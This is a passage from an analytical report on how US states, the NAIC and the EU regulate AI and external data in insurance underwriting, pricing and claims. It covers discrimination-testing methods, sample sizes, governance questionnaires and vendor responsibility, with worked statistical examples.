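The real gap of 5 percentage points is now measured as 3.5. But the errors may not be random. Black applicants who live in mostly White areas are more likely to be mislabeled, and if they are also richer and easier to approve, removing them from the Black group can make the measured gap larger than the real one.

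### Testing approvals

The draft's test of approvals uses logistic regression, a standard method for modelling a yes-or-no outcome:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × Hispanic + b₂ × Black + b₃ × API + controls

Here p is the probability of approval, API stands for Asian or Pacific Islander, and White applicants are the comparison group. The draft permits five controls: policy type, face amount (the sum the policy pays at death), age, gender and tobacco use. These let the regression compare applicants who are alike in those respects.

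The insurer first checks whether the difference for each group is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the groups had equal approval rates. It then converts the coefficient into a marginal effect, which is the difference in approval rates in percentage points. If a significant difference is 5 points or more, the insurer must go on to the test of single variables. For example, it would have to continue if otherwise similar White and Black applicants had approval rates of 80% and 74%, but could stop if the rates were 80% and 76%.

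The controls omit health history, which the American Academy of Actuaries suggested including. If one group has more serious illness, an insurer that applies the same medical standard to everyone will still approve a smaller share of that group, and the regression will attribute the difference to race. Colorado's Act allows differences in approval rates that are explained by risk, so some lawful systems would fail this test and move to the next stage.

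But controlling for health could hide a fault in a language model that extracts diagnoses. If the model exaggerated Black applicants' conditions more often than other applicants', the extra refusals would appear medically justified in the regression. The control is reliable only if someone has checked the diagnoses against the original records.

### Testing premiums

The insurer tests premiums using linear regression with the same controls and the premium per $1,000 of face amount as the outcome. If a group's difference is statistically significant and its premium rate is at least 5% above the average for all policies, the insurer must then test individual variables. For an average of $2.00, the threshold is $2.10.

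Read literally, this is a weaker requirement than a 5% gap between groups, because the average includes the group being tested. Suppose Black insureds pay $2.12, White insureds pay $2.00, and each group holds half of the policies. Black insureds pay 6% more than White insureds but only 2.9% more than the overall average of $2.06. Mayer Brown read the threshold simply as a difference of 5%.

Actuaries had a different complaint about this test, which was that the draft's policy types are too broad. "Permanent" insurance combines products with different guarantees and expected mortality, including some that need little medical underwriting, such as policies meant to cover funeral costs. If one group buys more of these, the regression may show a racial gap in premiums among people who would have paid the same for the same product. In a September letter, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024)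 agreed with other participants in the rule-making that life insurance premiums are generally a poor outcome to test, because they depend on many factors outside the models.

### Tracing a gap to single variables

An insurer that exceeds either threshold must look for the cause. It runs two regressions of its decisions on all the variables it used, one without race and one with it, and compares the coefficient of each external variable. If a coefficient differs, the draft deems the variable and any model that uses it unfairly discriminatory. The insurer must then fix the problem immediately and test the fix.

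The draft sets no minimum for this difference, so a change in a coefficient from 0.412 to 0.411 would count. The Academy pointed out that a regression estimates all its coefficients jointly, so adding a variable often changes the other coefficients. A variable could therefore fail the test because of this ordinary property of regression.

The test can also miss a perfect proxy, because it predicts the insurer's decisions instead of its claims costs. In the theory section's example, an insurer charged 120 in one area and 180 in another, although cost depended only on group. A regression of premium on area gives a coefficient of 60. Adding group leaves the coefficient at 60, since area already determines the premium exactly, so the insurer passes the test. Prince and Schwarcz's definition calls for the same check on claims costs. The coefficient on area would again be 60 at first, but it would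 fall to 0 once group was added.

In the draft's version, a coefficient may move for a technical reason. Insurers usually multiply pricing factors together, while a linear regression adds them up, and the race variable may capture some of the mismatch. A coefficient can also move because human underwriters departed from the model in ways that correlate with race. Those departures deserve investigation, but anyone following the test would attribute their effect to the external variable.

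The annual report would name the version of each model and give the number of applications tested, the reason for leaving any out, the gaps in approval rates, each group's average premium, the coefficients, and the steps taken to fix any problem. The data, however, would accumulate from year to year. If a system treated groups equally for three years and an update then caused a 12-point gap in the fourth, the average gap would be 3 points, which is below the threshold, assuming equal numbers of applications each year.

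### The industry's version and the present position

*Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) notes that the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, presented its own draft in June 2024. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) reviewed it in a letter that July. ACLI kept a sequence of initial screening, a search for the variables that contribute to a gap, and remediation. It gave insurers more choice over how to estimate race and referred them to the division's list of frequently asked questions, which the actuaries could not find. The actuaries welcomed the flexibility but questioned whether testing had to start with a regression, since a single insurer might have too few applications in Colorado for a statistically significant result.

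They also asked what ACLI meant by the "model outcome" that insurers would screen. Colorado's draft tests the final approval or premium, which includes the effect of any human reviewer. ACLI's wording could instead mean the model's own output, and a language model that only extracts diagnoses and dates has no approval rate to compare.

In September 2024 the actuaries asked for a check of the data before anyone builds a model, because they thought this could correct many problems before they affected outcomes. An insurer about to fine-tune a model on old claim files could do this by comparing the decisions recorded in those files by race. At a Colorado meeting on health insurance that April, several consumer groups had also questioned whether the data used to train models was suitable, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Holds Second Health Insurance Stakeholder Meeting*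 (2024). The Colorado Division of Insurance thought it might need separate testing rules for each line of insurance.

Colorado has yet to adopt any testing standard. Its governance regulation requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in an annual report. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance waived this requirement for life insurers' reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, and said it would expect the description after that. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a June 2026 version covers life, car and health insurers, and the waiver for each line of insurance now lasts until the division adopts testing rules for that line. The rest of the governance regulation still applies, including a duty to remedy unfair discrimination that quantitative testing detects.

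Other states are still adding requirements. Connecticut has proposed that insurers continually test AI in underwriting and claims and have a way to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026).

### New York's circular letter

New York's Department of Financial Services took a less prescriptive approach in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, adopted in July 2024. The letter sets out what the department expects in underwriting and pricing from the companies it supervises, which number roughly 1,960 according to Newsday. It does not cover claims. *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger et al., 2024) describes the letter's requirements in detail.

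The letter applies to AI systems as well as external data. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that performs functions normally associated with human intelligence, such as reasoning, and that an insurer uses at least partly to supplement traditional underwriting or pricing. This definition could include a language model that reads only medical records, a type of model that Colorado's draft would leave out.

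Under the letter, an insurer should carry out a proxy assessment of external data. The assessment checks how far the data correlates with membership of a protected class, using information the insurer already has or can infer by accepted statistical methods. A correlation does not by itself rule out using the data, but the insurer must then consider whether a legitimate business purpose requires it.

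A broader assessment applies to both external data and AI systems:

1. The insurer checks for disproportionate adverse effects on similarly situated people in a protected class. If it finds none, it may stop.
2. If there is such an effect, the insurer looks for a legitimate and lawful reason. Without one, it must change its use of the data or system and start again.
3. If there is a legitimate reason, the insurer searches for a less discriminatory alternative that would reasonably meet its business needs, and documents the search. It must adopt any alternative it finds and test that too. If it finds none, it repeats the search at least once a year.

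This resembles the disparate impact test from civil rights law. In its *CR Comment Letter on NY DFS Circular on Use of AI* (2024), Consumer Reports called the proposed circular's explicit recognition of disparate impact a significant step forward. It also argued that machine learning gives regulators a chance to make the search for alternatives more effective.

The department encourages insurers to use several statistical measures but sets no threshold for any of them. Suppose an insurer approves 880 of 1,100 White applicants and 825 of 1,100 Black applicants. Four of the suggested measures give these results:

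| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | 75% ÷ 80% | 0.94 |
| Denial odds ratio | (25 ÷ 75) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) | 1.33 |
| Standardised mean difference | 0.05 ÷ 0.417 | 0.12 |
| Z-test | 0.05 ÷ 0.0178 | 2.8 (p ≈ 0.005) |

The figure of 0.417 is the typical spread of individual outcomes, and 0.0178 is the standard error of the gap. The same decisions can be described as 6% fewer approvals or as 33% higher odds of denial. These two measures differ more when denials are rare. With approval rates of 98% and 96%, the adverse impact ratio is 0.98, but the odds of denial are about twice as high for the second group. An insurer that can choose its own measure and threshold therefore has some influence over the test result.

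The other two suggested measures concern causes. Marginal effects estimate how a small change in one variable affects the chance of an unfavourable decision. "Drivers of disparity" are the variables behind a gap. An insurer may identify them with regression coefficients, sensitivity analysis or Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. Both measures are straightforward only when the system's inputs are a list of variables.

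The letter covers changes to systems more fully than Colorado's draft does. Insurers should test an AI system before using it, at regular intervals afterwards, and whenever they make a material change. They should also keep records of annual tests for drift, a gradual change in a system's output. But the quantitative tests apply only where an insurer can reasonably infer from its data who belongs to a protected class, and the department does not expect insurers to collect more data. New York's protected classes include victims of domestic abuse and living organ donors, who can't be identified from names and addresses.

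The letter also calls for a qualitative assessment. The insurer must be able to explain how the system works and show a logical relationship between its variables and a person's risk. An actuary can do this for a pricing formula one factor at a time. If a language model makes a recommendation after reading a doctor's letter, the insurer could explain why a diagnosis matters, but it could not easily show that the recommendation came from the diagnosis rather than from the way the doctor described the patient.

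### Car insurance in the District of Columbia

The District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2024) has completed an outcome study of real insurance data. It collected quotes, premiums and losses for 2019 to 2021 from 23 insurers, which it describes as all those selling private car insurance in the District. An earlier examination of some insurers' models had found no factor that directly introduced bias, but could not determine whether the models had unintentional effects. For the new study, the department examined the models' results instead of asking for detailed descriptions of the models.

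O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, which also helped Colorado implement its Act, did the analysis. It limited the main comparison to policies with one driver and one vehicle, which made up 64% of policies, and assigned each policyholder their most probable race according to BIFSG. White drivers paid an average of $705 a year, Asian and Pacific Islander drivers $722, and Hispanic drivers $849. Black drivers paid $1,031, which was $326, or 46%, more than white drivers.

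The analysts then added controls one after another to a linear regression of premium on race. Driving record explained some of the gap, because Black drivers had more recorded at-fault accidents and minor violations. Controlling for the driver's age and sex, driving record, marital status, vehicle age, coverage limits and several other variables reduced the gap by about a sixth, to $271. Modelling the logarithm of the premium, to suit insurers' multiplicative formulas, gave substantially the same results.

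The data did not include credit-based insurance scores, the value of the car, or discounts for owning a home or buying several policies. Any of these might account for part of the remaining $271. The department was not sure it would accept them as explanations, because some correlate with race and, in its view, arguably have no rational connection to accidents. It proposed a future "balancing test" that would weigh how much a factor helps predict claims against how far it acts as a proxy for race. It also noted that no insurer had reported taking steps to reduce potential bias before using a rating factor.

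Losses make the result harder to interpret. For 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020, the analysts could compare premiums with the claims that insurers had paid:

| Inferred race | Average premium | Average loss | Losses as share of premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 38% |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 60% |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 43% |
| White | $710 | $256 | 36% |

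Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much in premiums as white drivers but had 2.38 times the losses. After losses, insurers kept an average of $413 from each Black driver's policy and $453 from each white driver's. As a group, Black drivers therefore did not pay more than their claims would justify, so Colorado's definition would probably not cover the $326 gap in premiums. A disparate impact claim could still start from that gap.

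Neither comparison shows whether individual drivers of similar risk paid the same. Within each group, more than 80% of drivers had no claims and a few had very large ones, so two years of such data are weak evidence of any one person's risk. A Black driver with a clean record may have paid extra because her recorded characteristics resembled those of people who claim more often. The study could not rule this out, because it did not estimate expected losses for people of different races who were alike on the facts insurers may use. Paid claims are also an imperfect measure of accidents because, as the department noted, wealthier drivers can afford to pay for some damage themselves instead of claiming.

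In a separate analysis of 84,565 pairs of consecutive policies, one extra claim raised the next premium by about $30, and the increase was similar for Black and white drivers. But Black drivers paid $35 more for the next policy than white drivers with the same previous premium and number of claims. The department concluded that claims could not explain much of the $271, although it would have needed a longer claims history to be certain.

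Consumer advocates and insurers drew opposite conclusions from the study. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024), its director of insurance, Douglas Heller, said the findings should lead the District to prevent unfairness in the market. NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, called the methodology flawed and said the results did not support a claim of unfair discrimination in any case. The two groups disagree mostly about the definition of unfair discrimination. The Federation emphasised the difference in premiums, while NAMIC defended matching rates to risk.

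### How many decisions a test needs

The DC study had hundreds of thousands of policies from an entire market. A single insurer testing one version of one model has far fewer decisions. The number it needs in each group to detect a difference between approval rates p₁ and p₂ is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. For approval rates of 80% and 75%:

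n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,100

The insurer therefore needs about 2,200 decisions in total if the groups are equal in size. Errors in estimated race raise this number. In the earlier example, they reduced the visible gap to 3.5 points, which by the same formula requires about 2,200 decisions per group.

Groups are rarely equal in size. Suppose 5% of a life insurer's applicants are Black and 75% are White. Having many White applicants slightly lowers the number of Black applicants the insurer needs, but it still needs about 620, even if it knows everyone's race. That requires about 12,400 applications in total, which would take about six years at 2,000 a year. The Academy had such insurers in mind when it asked Colorado how the test should work for small and fraternal companies.

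If an insurer's real gap is exactly at Colorado's 5-point threshold, random variation will put the estimate below the threshold about half the time, no matter how much data the insurer has. With 1,100 decisions in each group, the real gap must be about 6.5 points for the estimate to have an 80% chance of crossing the threshold. The threshold does answer the Academy's objection that very large samples make even trivial differences statistically significant.

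All these figures assume that the system stays the same while the decisions accumulate. Scoring models often do, since the insurer decides when to change the formula, but the vendor of a language model may replace the base model. Suppose an insurer makes 200 decisions a month in each group. It needs five and a half months to reach 1,100 decisions per group. If the vendor replaces the model after three months, the insurer has only 600 per group from the old version, which gives it a 55% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. It could combine decisions from the two versions, but then a gap of 10 points in one and none in the other would look like a steady 5-point gap.

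Instead of waiting, the insurer can run old applications through the new version and compare the recommendations by estimated race. It can then test before deployment, as New York expects, and use the same 2,200 files for every version. The files must not be among the examples used for fine-tuning, or the model may partly reproduce decisions it was trained on. Rerunning files leaves out the human reviewer. If an underwriter changes one recommendation in five, the insurer still has to wait for real cases to learn whether she does so equally for both groups.

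### When the input is text

Comparing outcomes works for a fine-tuned language model much as it does for a scoring model, but the insurer has to choose the outcome carefully. Colorado's test of approvals has only two outcomes, approval and denial. If a disability insurer used the same test, the warehouse supervisor would count as approved even if the policy excluded her back injury. A language model that recommended such exclusions more often for Black applicants could pass that test, and a test of premiums might not reveal the difference either. The insurer would have to compare exclusions separately, along with requests for extra records and delays if the model influences those.

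A gap in final decisions also doesn't show which part of the deployment caused it. The insurer could compare decisions before and after it introduced the language model. Suppose it approved 80% of both White and Black applicants before, and 80% of White and 75% of Black applicants afterwards. To detect that change with the same significance level and power, it would need about 2,100 decisions per group in each period, nearly twice as many as for a single comparison. It would also have to assume that nothing else, such as the mix of applicants or the underwriting manual, changed between the periods.

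Colorado's test of single variables cannot be applied to letters in the same way, because a letter has no fixed set of variables to put in the regression. An analyst could make a column for each word, but with 5,000 different words and 2,200 decisions, an ordinary regression has no unique solution. She could include only the diagnoses that the model extracted, but the regression would leave out everything else the model read. The draft also compares coefficients only for external variables, so it would ignore a proxy in the applicant's medical information even if that proxy had its own column.

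A gap caused by a language model is also harder to fix than one caused by a credit score, which the insurer can simply remove. The insurer won't know beforehand whether to change the instructions, the fine-tuning examples or the base model, and it must repeat the test after each attempt.

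## Governance documents, questionnaires and examinations

Colorado's testing rule is still a draft, but its governance rule is in force, and insurance departments in about half the states expect insurers to keep similar records. Twelve states also tried out a common questionnaire on AI in 2026. A supervisor can learn from this paperwork which models an insurer uses, who is responsible for them and what tests the insurer reports, but will find it much harder to learn whether a model discriminates.

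### What Colorado insurers document

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies to insurers that use external consumer data, or algorithms and predictive models that draw on it, in any insurance practice. The original version, which took effect in November 2023, covered only life insurers. According to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), the division adopted the extension to private car insurance and health benefit plans on 20 August 2025. It took effect that October.

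The regulation lists 14 components of a governance framework, several of which assign responsibility. The board or one of its committees must oversee the framework, senior managers must answer for strategy, and a group drawn from departments such as legal, actuarial and data science must govern the data and models. The insurer must also keep an up-to-date inventory of its external data and models, with version control and a description of each item's purpose and outputs. It must explain any material change to the inventory, describe how it monitors models for drift, and document how it chooses vendors. People who receive an adverse decision must get the information they need to take meaningful action. At a health insurer, a doctor or other provider must be ultimately responsible when these tools inform a decision to deny or modify a request for treatment.

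Insurers keep most of this on file and send the division a summary. The annual report must address 13 of the 14 components in no more than ten pages. It gives the title and qualifications of everyone responsible for compliance, and an officer signs it. An insurer that can't attest to compliance submits a corrective action plan instead. Life insurers report every December, and car and health insurers every July, starting in 2026. The division can request the underlying documents, and its penalties range from fines to the loss of a licence.

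The rule is weakest on testing. Its framework is meant to reveal whether data and models may cause unfair discrimination by race, the only protected trait it names. Insurers must remedy any such discrimination that testing detects, but this duty has little effect so far because the division has not yet established the testing requirements it depends on. The rule also requires insurers to describe this testing in their annual report, but a separate division bulletin waives that requirement for now.

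The rule also leaves out much of what language models read. For health insurers, external data does not include medical records. If a health insurer's model read only those records and the insurer used no external data elsewhere, an officer would only have to attest once a year that it used none. The rule covers three lines of insurance, and disability income is not one of them, so the warehouse supervisor's insurer would not have to report on a model that handled her claim.

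### The Model Bulletin

The NAIC's Model Bulletin has a wider scope because it applies whether or not an insurer uses external data. NAIC (2023) wrote it for state insurance departments to issue in their own names. It restates insurers' duty to comply with insurance law in decisions affecting consumers, even when AI makes or supports those decisions. According to the NAIC's summary, regulators expect each insurer to have a written programme for its AI systems, proportionate to their risk, and to ensure that decisions are accurate and do not violate unfair trade practice laws. The bulletin also lists the documents a department may request in an investigation or examination.

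AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving 'Bias' in Text* (2023) reports that trade groups objected to the word "bias" in the bulletin, saying it did not meet the legal standard the industry uses. The NAIC kept the word. But the bulletin's term "adverse consumer outcome" is narrower than bias, since it covers only decisions that both harm a consumer and violate an insurance standard. For example, an insurer might find that its model approves 80% of White applicants and 70% of Black applicants, and conclude that differences in health explain the gap. If state law permits such a gap, the insurer could truthfully report no adverse consumer outcomes.

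By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had rules or guidance of their own, which leaves 22 states with neither. The NAIC's list doesn't show whether each state's version contains every element of the model bulletin. Connecticut's version adds an annual certification by insurers (Day Pitney, *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin*, 2024).

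### The four exhibits of the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

To find out what an insurer does under its programme, examiners can use the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a set of optional questionnaires called exhibits. They can add these to an ordinary examination of the insurer's finances or treatment of customers. Version 5.0, from late August 2026, has four exhibits.

In *Exhibit A*, the insurer counts its AI systems in 13 areas of the business, from marketing to reinsurance. It enters separate totals for generalized linear models, generative or agentic models, and all others, first for models with a direct consumer impact and again for those with a material financial impact. An examiner can see whether a claims department uses language models. But generative and agentic models share a column, so an entry of 3 could mean three tools that draft recommendations or three that pay claims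 on their own.

Those columns could omit some language models. Under the NAIC's definitions, a model has direct consumer impact if it automates a decision or advises the person making it, whereas one that only provides information counts as "support". A model that extracts diagnoses from the supervisor's medical records would probably count as support, even though a missed diagnosis could change her risk class. It would be included in the total number of systems in use but not in the number with direct consumer impact. The examiner could still find it in the model inventory that Exhibit A also requests, which lists each model's use and its risk before any controls.

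*Exhibit B* covers the governance programme and can be completed in either of two formats. In the narrative format, the insurer describes how its board receives reports, whether a person reviews the output of models that affect consumers, how it finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system. It also states whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who developed it. In the checklist format, the insurer gives the document and page where its programme deals with each of 16 topics, such as evaluating the risk of adverse consumer outcomes.

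A page reference shows only that a policy exists. According to the NAIC's minutes, Imsirovic, the AM Best analyst, told state regulators in August that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice.

*Exhibit C* has 15 entries for each high-risk model in use, including its version, purpose, developer, limitations, date of last testing and any regulatory action over its use. In entry 11, the insurer discusses how it tested the model's outputs before deployment and how it monitors them now. Unfair discrimination is one of the examples given, along with accuracy, drift and unfair trade practices. The insurer sets its own criteria for high risk.

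*Exhibit D* lists 25 types of data, including income, job history, medical information, voice analysis and social media. For each type used to train or test a model, the insurer describes the use and names the source. Age, gender and race share one row. This format suits a pricing model, which might need five rows. A model fine-tuned on closed claim files might need most of the 25, because letters and call notes mention people's jobs, families, addresses and illnesses. The form has no row for free text, though a regulator can add one. An insurer could tick nearly everything or enter only "medical", and an examiner would learn little from either answer. The insurer is also unlikely to know what data the developer used to train the base model.

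### Completing Exhibit C for a fine-tuned claims model

Suppose a disability insurer licenses a base model from a vendor and fine-tunes it on 20,000 closed claim files. The model reads each new claim and recommends payment, further investigation or denial, and an examiner at the insurer makes the decision. The insurer might complete the main entries of Exhibit C like this:

| Entry | Insurer's answer | What the state's examiner would still not know |
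|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Claims assistant, version 2.1 | Which version of the base model it uses |
| Model type | Generative | That the insurer fine-tuned it |
| Development | Mix of vendor and internal | Whose past decisions it learned from |
| Limitations | Disability claims only | How well it reads unusual or poorly written letters |
| Role | Augments: a person decides | How often the person disagrees with it, and for which claimants |
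| Testing | 94% agreement with past decisions on 1,000 files; no statistically significant difference in recommendations by estimated race | The size of each group, the gap itself and the method |
| Date of last test | 14 March 2026 | Whether anything has changed since |

An insurer could answer every question on the form truthfully without mentioning fine-tuning, though a careful one might volunteer more. The supplement's appendix defines "internally trained" models, which learn from a company's own data, and "externally trained" models, which build on a third party's pre-trained model. A fine-tuned model fits both definitions, but the exhibits don't use either term.

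The model's agreement with past decisions could differ widely between groups even though it is 94% overall. If 900 of the test files came from group A and 100 from group B, the model might have agreed with past decisions in 855 of the group A files (95%) and 85 of the group B files (85%), which is 94% of all files. Agreement is also a poor standard if the past decisions were skewed, because a model that copied them perfectly would score 100%.

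The result on race is weaker than it sounds because the test sample is small. Suppose the model would recommend payment for 80% of all claimants in group A and 75% of those in group B. With 900 test files from group A and 100 from group B, an insurer would report "no statistically significant difference" about four times in five. The test would miss even a 10-point gap about 45% of the time. Version 5.0 does not prescribe a sample size, a measure or a pass mark, and an insurer that had tested 10,000 files could give the same answer.

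The test date has a similar weakness. If the vendor replaced the base model in June, the insurer could still correctly give 14 March as its test date in September, even though it had never tested the system it was now using. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* lists change histories among the documents regulators are looking at, but Exhibit C has no entry for them. Colorado's regulation requires an explanation of material changes but doesn't define "material", so an insurer could decide that a vendor's update isn't material.

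The form is more useful as a starting point. Under the supplement's instructions, the answers should affect what the examiner does next. She could request the number of files and the rate of recommended payments for each group, the method for estimating race, and proof that the test files were not among the fine-tuning examples. She could also have the insurer run the same 1,000 files through the current version. Those results would give her a small outcome test of the model's recommendations. But she would have to know to make these requests, because the form has no prompts for them.

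Imsirovic suggested other signs that governance is working: a threshold that a company changed after monitoring found a problem, a case in which a reviewer altered the result, and a new test after a vendor's update. He called a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to a change. Examples of the three actions he listed are harder to produce than a policy. They would show that someone at the insurer has the authority to intervene, but not whether reviewers correct the model equally often for both groups. Imsirovic also told regulators that he had not seen much written documentation of this kind, and that the answer he heard most consistently was that a human is in the loop.

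### The 2026 pilot and the dispute over scope

Twelve states tested the supplement in 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The pilot began on 2 March and was due to run through September, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (2026). Some states used the supplement in examinations already planned, and others sent it to companies as a separate questionnaire. Nathan Houdek, Wisconsin's insurance commissioner and the working group's chair, said in August that the states had met almost weekly. His update covered the process but gave no findings about insurers' models.

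The pilot led to several changes in version 5.0. The NAIC's staff gave generative and agentic models their own column in Exhibit A and made the request for a model inventory explicit. They added questions about explainability and the oversight of vendors' models to Exhibit B. They also defined "agentic AI" and "direct consumer impact", and removed the definition of "degree of potential harm to consumers". None of the changes introduced a standard for testing.

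The NAIC planned two more rounds of public comment, on versions 5.0 and 6.0, and then a vote on version 7.0 at its national meeting in November 2026. It is unclear whether members adopted a final version there.

Industry groups had opposed much of the project from the start. In *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, Hilton described heavy criticism from trade associations shortly before the pilot. Much of the argument was about scope. Comments on version 2.0 covered the tool's purpose, its reach and the counts in Exhibit A. In one letter in the NAIC's collection, a commenter suggested leaving the data questions in Exhibit D to a separate privacy working group.

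Regulators responded by making it easier to limit the supplement's use. Version 5.0 states that it only supplements existing examination handbooks, which govern how examiners choose companies to question. An examiner may stop after Exhibit A if a company's use of AI is small or low-risk, and may leave out generalized linear models. To reduce the burden, a company may offer its existing inventory in place of Exhibit A, and a regulator may accept answers already given to another state. The text also says it is not intended to create new requirements for an insurer's AI programme.

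The supplement relies on each state's law for confidentiality and advises regulators to cite the relevant statutes when they request information, so protection may differ between states. Confidentiality also means that consumer groups and researchers can't normally check an insurer's answers, so any scrutiny has to come from the examiner.

Regulators may let a company use its own threshold of materiality, which could weaken the supplement as a check on discrimination. The supplement defines materiality as the dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the company's finances. If a claims model wrongly denies 300 claims worth $20,000 each, the $6 million total may be immaterial to an insurer that pays out billions, but each claimant has lost $20,000. The consumer columns in Exhibit A partly address this problem, but Exhibit C still instructs companies to consider materiality when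 they decide which models are high-risk.

Consumer advocates have asked for stronger evidence in other proceedings, and their arguments also apply to these four exhibits. Consumer groups questioned Colorado insurers' training data. Exhibit D would show them what kinds of data an insurer used, but not whether the past decisions in its claim files were fair. Consumer Reports wanted New York to make the search for less discriminatory alternatives more effective, but none of the exhibits includes a question about such a search.

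### California, Washington and Europe

California took part in the pilot and has since begun its own inquiry. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the state's insurance department is surveying insurers about their AI systems, governance and vendors, with answers due on 30 December 2026. The department will hold a public workshop on 15 December, on topics that include fairness, human oversight and insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology. It will use the results to decide whether it needs further safeguards, transparency standards or guidance. Insurers' answers will have the same limits as those in the supplement.

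Federal politicians have so far not stopped states from regulating AI. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to do so, but that six months later they were increasingly regulating it while Congress had stalled. State insurance laws have some extra protection because, under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law does not generally override them unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance, though Congress could still write such a law.

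The European Union's AI Act goes further than the US questionnaires because it attaches legal duties to particular uses. It classes AI systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. The provider of such a system, usually its developer, must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. An insurer that adapts a general-purpose model for one of these uses can become the provider and take on those duties. An insurer that deploys a high-risk system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

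Under strict conditions, the Act allows a provider to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when it needs the data to detect and correct bias. This addresses one obstacle that US insurers face in testing, although the insurer would still have to obtain the data. The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so when insurers must comply depends on the outcome of that proposal.

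Claims handling is not on the Act's list of high-risk insurance uses, so the disability insurer's claims model would probably not be subject to these duties in Europe. EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance and risk management advises national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. It says insurers should take measures in proportion to the risk, covering data governance, fairness, record-keeping, explainability and human oversight. Like the NAIC's supplement, the opinion does not specify a statistical test or a pass mark.

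## Rules for models and data bought from vendors

Many insurers buy software from vendors, which often build it on another company's general-purpose model. An examiner who asks an insurer how it trained a model may therefore learn that another company did. US regulators hold the insurer responsible for the resulting decisions. The NAIC is also drafting a framework that would let regulators get information directly from vendors. The July 2026 draft leaves out claims and covers only property and casualty insurance, which includes home and car insurance.

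### What each company knows and can change

Suppose the warehouse supervisor buys a house and applies for home insurance. An inspector writes a report on the house, and the insurer runs it through a vendor's software. The vendor has fine-tuned a developer's base model to read such reports and recommend whether to accept the applicant. Each company has only part of the information that a test for discrimination would need:

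| Company | What it knows | What it can change | What it often doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original training data and the results of general tests | The base model | Who the applicants are and what the insurer decides |
| Software vendor | The fine-tuning examples, the instructions and its own test results | Fine-tuning, instructions and retrieved documents | The original training data and the applicants' later claims |
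| Insurer | Its applicants, final decisions and later claims | Acceptance rules, human review and choice of vendor | The fine-tuning examples and the version of the base model |

Some developers keep the model's weights and run it on their own computers, so the vendor sends in text and gets text back. When such a developer retires a version, the vendor has to move to a new one. Other developers publish the weights, so a vendor can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. An insurer that does its own fine-tuning at least knows which past decisions the model learned from.

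### The Model Bulletin's vendor terms

The NAIC's Model Bulletin addresses vendors only through what it expects of insurers. An insurer's written AI programme should cover due diligence, which means checking a vendor and its product to ensure that decisions made with the product meet the insurer's own legal duties. Its contracts with vendors should let it audit them or receive reports from a qualified auditor, and should require them to cooperate when a regulator investigates the insurer's use of the product. The insurer should also use these rights.

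The bulletin expects these contract terms only "where appropriate and available". Mondaq's *NAIC Considers Use of and Reliance on Third Party AI Systems* reports that while the NAIC was drafting the bulletin in 2023, groups representing small and mid-size insurers objected that those insurers had little leverage over vendors' contracts. An audit right binds only the company that signed the contract. Unless the vendor has a similar right against the base model's developer, an audit of the home insurance software would cover the fine-tuning examples but not the base model.

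The insurer remains responsible because it holds the licence and makes the decision, so the laws against unfair discrimination apply to it. There is a practical reason too. Suppose the software misreads the age of the roof in 4% of typed inspection reports and 12% of handwritten ones. In the vendor's test files, 10% of reports were handwritten in each of two racial groups, so the error rate was 4.8% for both and the vendor reported no gap. At one insurer, 10% of group A's reports are handwritten but 50% of group B's are:

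group A: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%

group B: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% = 8%

The vendor's result was correct for its own files, but only a test on the insurer's files could reveal the gap.

### The NAIC's draft framework

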